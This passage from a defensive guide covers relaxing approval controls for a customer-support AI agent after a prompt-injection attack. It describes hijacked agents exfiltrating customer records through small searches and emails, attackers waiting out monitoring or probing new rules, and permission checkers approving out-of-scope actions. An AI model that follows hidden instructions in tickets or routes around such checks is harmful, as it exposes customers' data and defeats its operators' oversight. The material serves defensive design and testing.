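| Bulk exports | export_records | One scheduled report to a fixed internal folder |
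| Never released | None | Other exports covering more than one customer, attachments, and email to any other address, all need approval |

Reads are the first calls to run without confirmation, because a hijacked agent that loads a customer's record still can't easily send it anywhere while reviewers check its emails and chat replies. Memory notes need tighter limits than most reversible writes, since a free-text note could restart the attack. A label such as "parcel late twice" leaves the attacker almost no room for instructions.

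Emails to customers are the hardest calls to exempt safely from approval, because the ticket's sender may be the attacker. *From Agent Traces to Trust* suggests that an email tool might accept only arguments that come from the user's authorised intent, verified tool results or explicit approval. The retailer could let the agent choose among standard replies and have the program fill in the order number and delivery date from the database. The agent would then have no free text where it could hide another customer's details. Replies that the agent writes itself would still need approval until the retailer had tested a rule for them.

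The retailer should relax confirmation for one tool at a time, so that it knows which change caused a problem, and keep each stage for at least a week to include weekend traffic and weekly jobs. Some products make a small trial awkward. In GitLab, for example, a project's rule can't be looser than its group's. An owner who wanted to try a looser rule in one project would have to loosen it for the whole group and set stricter rules in the other projects. Those stricter rules would stay until someone removed them.

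Some calls should always need approval, however well the agent behaves. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a fixed limit on what an agent may do, within which good conduct can earn it more freedom. This protects the operator from an attacker who waits, because the agent can't earn permission to export the whole customer database through weeks of harmless searches.

### Permissions that expire

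*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that an agent's access to tools be "narrow, temporary, auditable, and revocable." A grant for the retailer's first stage might look like this:

```
tool:        search_customers
condition:   customer is the sender of the open ticket
max_results: 1
daily_limit: 300 searches
starts:      2026-12-07 09:00 UTC
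expires:     2026-12-14 11:00 UTC
after that:  ask a person
owner:       head of customer support
```

If the grant has an expiry date and people forget about it, confirmation resumes instead of the access staying open. The grant should expire during working hours, because if it ran out at 3 a.m. with no reviewer on duty, every search would time out and the agent would stop answering tickets.

Limiting each search to the customer who sent the ticket matters more than the daily limit. With that restriction, a hijacked agent could make all 300 searches and still see only the records of people who had written in. The program has to take the sender's identity from the ticket system, because a hijacked agent could supply another customer's identity.

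### Testing a rule on the decision log

By the end of the incident, the retailer has a record of the calls its agent proposed and what reviewers decided. It can test a proposed rule against that record by counting the harmful calls the rule would have allowed and the harmless calls it would have held. In this example, with invented figures, the log contains 2,800 customer searches from two weeks, and investigators have established that 40 were part of the attack.

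| Searches that would run without approval | Harmful searches allowed, of 40 | Harmless searches held, of 2,760 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those returning up to five customers | 31 | 14 |
| Those for the ticket's sender only | 0 | 276 |

The five-customer rule would hardly interrupt anyone, but it would have missed most of the attack because the attacker kept the searches small. The sender-only rule would have caught everything and added 276 reviews over two weeks. At 20 seconds each, those reviews take about an hour and a half in total, which is well worth the time.

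The retailer should label calls as harmful or harmless based on the investigation, not on the reviewers' decisions. If a reviewer approved a hostile search and the retailer therefore labelled it harmless, a rule would score better on the test for allowing that search. The test should also include refused calls, with their full arguments, because they include most of the known attacks.

A rule can also fit one attack too closely. If the retailer writes its rules using the first week's calls and tests them on the second week's, both weeks may contain the same attacker using the same method. Attacks that the rule's author has never seen make a better test. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against attacks from Apollo Research, Apollo tested it again on a set of attacks that Anthropic could not access. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about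 2% of those it had previously caught. An operator that changes a rule should therefore rerun old attacks as well as new ones.

Old records can't show what the agent would have done next if a refused call had run. Testing a proposed rule on live traffic fills part of that gap. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting that evaluates every request against a proposed policy and records the decision without enforcing it. AWS counts the requests whose outcome the policy would have changed. If a proposed block would have changed none over a long period, enforcing it shouldn't disrupt current traffic. If a proposed rule lets more calls through, each changed outcome is a call for someone to examine.

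AWS recommends days or weeks of production traffic, preferably checked against examples already labelled as benign or malicious. A separate setting on the whole policy engine, also called LOG_ONLY, stops the gateway from enforcing any policy. An operator who meant to test one rule but changed this setting instead would switch off every block.

### What 300 clean calls can prove

Suppose reviewers check 300 calls of one kind and find nothing harmful. If each call has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

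(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. With 300 clean calls, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher than 1%, 300 clean calls in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

A rate of 1% could still do a great deal of damage, because the retailer's agent makes 2,000 calls a day and 20 of them would be harmful. Reviewers would have to check 6,000 calls and find no harmful ones to lower the bound to one a day. The bound also applies only to the kind of call they checked, so 300 clean searches provide no bound on harmful emails.

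Medical researchers use the same calculation when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked, and that is a serious problem for approval logs. If reviewers recognise only a fraction d of harmful calls, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

With the 59.6% catch rate in Yan's experiment, 300 clean approvals support a bound of 1.7%. The bound rises to about 7% with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and to 20% with their 5% rate late in a session. The retailer can estimate the catch rate d by planting test requests, or it can have a fresh reviewer re-examine a random sample of approved calls.

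The calls aren't independent either. If 300 calls come from 30 tickets, and a malicious ticket corrupts everything the agent does while handling it, the retailer has effectively tested only 30 tickets. The upper bound on the share of malicious tickets is then about 10%. Checking a few calls from each of many tickets would reveal more than checking every call from a few tickets.

Attackers can also change their behaviour once they notice that someone is refusing calls. They may wait until confirmation ends, or study the new rules and find a harmful request that the rules allow. Even many clean calls during the quiet period can't rule this out, so the retailer also needs fixed limits, deliberate attacks on its own agent and a way to bring confirmation back.

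### Letting a model write the rules

Writing rules by hand takes time, but a language model can draft them from examples. Xiao and colleagues tested this with AIR, their system for detecting and repairing incidents. They gave GPT-5 three developer-written rules, a description of the agent's tools and sample tasks from the test data, and nobody corrected the rules it produced.

| Agent | Incidents detected with developers' rules | Incidents detected with GPT-5's rules |
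| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 95.6% of 567 | 84.6% of 557 |
| Household | 100% of 143 | 96.0% of 149 |
| Browser | 93.6% of 47 | 88.6% of 44 |

The totals differ because each set of rules had its own run, so small gaps may not mean much, especially for the browser agent. The coding agent's 11-percentage-point gap is harder to dismiss. Some of the machine-written rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but not other dangerous objects. Others were too vague to identify a particular danger, and some called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct the rules.

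The researchers also ran the same sample of tasks three times to test whether the rules AIR writes after each incident prevented a recurrence. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in 100 coding tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 household tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 browser tasks. This shows that the rules prevent a recurrence when the same tasks are repeated, which is useful after an attack, but a new attacker wouldn't repeat the old attack so exactly.

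The retailer could have a model draft rules from its log, have a person edit them, and then apply them to the recorded calls. The log contains the attacker's hidden text, which might influence the model. Giving the model only the tool names, arguments and labels would reduce that risk, though an attacker can plant text in an argument too.

Having a model judge each call is riskier than having it draft a fixed rule that people can read. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Given only the user's original request, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of actions outside its scope. The study attributes some of these errors to missing information about what the user had authorised. A retailer that replaced its reviewers with such a checker should at least state in writing what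 the agent may do for each type of ticket.

### Widening autonomy one class at a time

Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* proposes a gradual move from manual work to automation for agents that help repair software services. Elastic sells the workflow product that the article describes. In the first stage, the agent only gathers evidence. In the second, it recommends one specific action. In the third, it carries out that action if a person approves, and in the fourth, it acts alone for a type of incident in which the approach has proved reliable. Elastic's example is an out-of-date price cache on a single server.

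Elastic advises against removing the approval step after only a few successes. It suggests measuring how often reviewers accept, edit or decline a proposal, how long requests wait, whether the action runs and fixes the problem, and how often someone has to reverse it. After the step is removed, the software still collects evidence, checks permissions, verifies the result, keeps an audit record and sends uncertain cases back to a person.

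Relaxing approval one class at a time would suit the retailer, which could start with late-parcel tickets and keep approval for refunds and complaints. But Elastic's measures are for an agent that might make mistakes, not one that an attacker might control. An email that sends a stolen customer file counts as a successful action if it arrives, and acceptance rates could be high because reviewers have stopped reading what they approve. Elastic gives no thresholds for the measures, and its worked example only simulates clearing the cache. The retailer would have to add its own test attacks and decide what result was good enough.

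*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives a formula for promotion. It divides an agent's outputs into windows and calculates the share in each that a person had to correct. An agent moves up a level on a particular skill only if its correction rate is below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier, it passes any automatic quality check, and a person authorises the move. Taken literally, the formula rules out promotion for an agent that needed no corrections in either window, because its correction rate has not fallen.

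Weber and Taneja work for Pheo. Their small pilot measured the quality of the agent's writing, not whether promotions were safe. They acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention, and they recommend planting test cases to check for this.

### What should bring full confirmation back

In Weber and Taneja's design, promotion needs a person's authorisation but demotion is automatic. That imbalance makes sense after a compromise, because restoring confirmation by mistake costs some staff time, whereas leaving it off by mistake could cost the customer database. The retailer might restore full confirmation when any of these things happens:

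- The agent searches for an invented customer whom no real ticket mentions.
- The program refuses several calls in a row. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three consecutive blocks or 20 in a session, but a retailer that has just been attacked might choose one.
- The agent exceeds its budget of calls. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives each agent and session such a budget, and hands the incident to a person after repeated refusals.
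- Someone changes the model, its standing instructions or its tools, so that earlier evidence may no longer apply.
- The logs stop arriving.

Anyone can open a ticket, so an attacker could set off some of these triggers on purpose to slow the service down. The retailer can limit the slowdown by first restoring confirmation only for the session that read the suspicious ticket. It would extend confirmation to all of the agent's sessions if the agent proposed a harmful call or the same pattern appeared in other sessions.

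Tightening the rules also has to stop calls that are already waiting to run. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. In one example, a trading agent's order is authorised under version 41 and joins a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit and creates version 42. The program that submits orders rejects the queued order, which must be authorised again before it can run. The retailer's email queue would need the same check, or a message released that morning could go out after the alarm.

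Shajari tested the design, including the rejection of outdated actions, in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker, but those tests covered only trading. As with an outdated refund, the program has to check the email just before sending it, not when it joins the queue.

### Old rules or stricter ones

Once the agent has passed through the stages, the retailer still has to choose its everyday rules, and it may have good reasons to go back to the old ones. If the attacker used a stolen token without going through the agent, stricter approval rules wouldn't prevent another such theft. They would also produce more prompts. Anthropic says that Gusto, a customer, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

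But the attacker now knows the old rules and may have told others. The retailer also can't permanently remove the threat of hidden instructions in tickets, because it has to keep reading tickets from strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, recommends introducing agents in steps and limiting them to low-risk tasks. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the agency wants autonomy to increase only as confidence and safeguards mature.

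Stricter rules may take little of reviewers' time if they are narrow. Reviewing 40 extra calls a day at 20 seconds each takes about 13 minutes a day, or 81 hours a year. A retailer could easily justify that time to protect its customer database, but not a list of shop opening hours.

To choose between the two sets of rules, the retailer could test each in an isolated copy of the system against the original attack, reworded versions of it and some unfamiliar attacks, and count how many thefts each set allowed. It could then use recorded traffic to count how many harmless calls each would hold. It should also check whether staff bypass the stricter rules in practice, which would remove their protection. Waiting for another attack would be a poor way to choose, because attacks may be rare and a month without one proves little.

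The retailer should keep the stricter rule for any calls where the old one would allow a theft that the stricter one stops. Where both rules stop the same attacks, it can return to the old one and save the reviewers' time. The result may well differ by tool. For example, searches might return to the old rule within weeks, while bulk exports might stay under the stricter one permanently.
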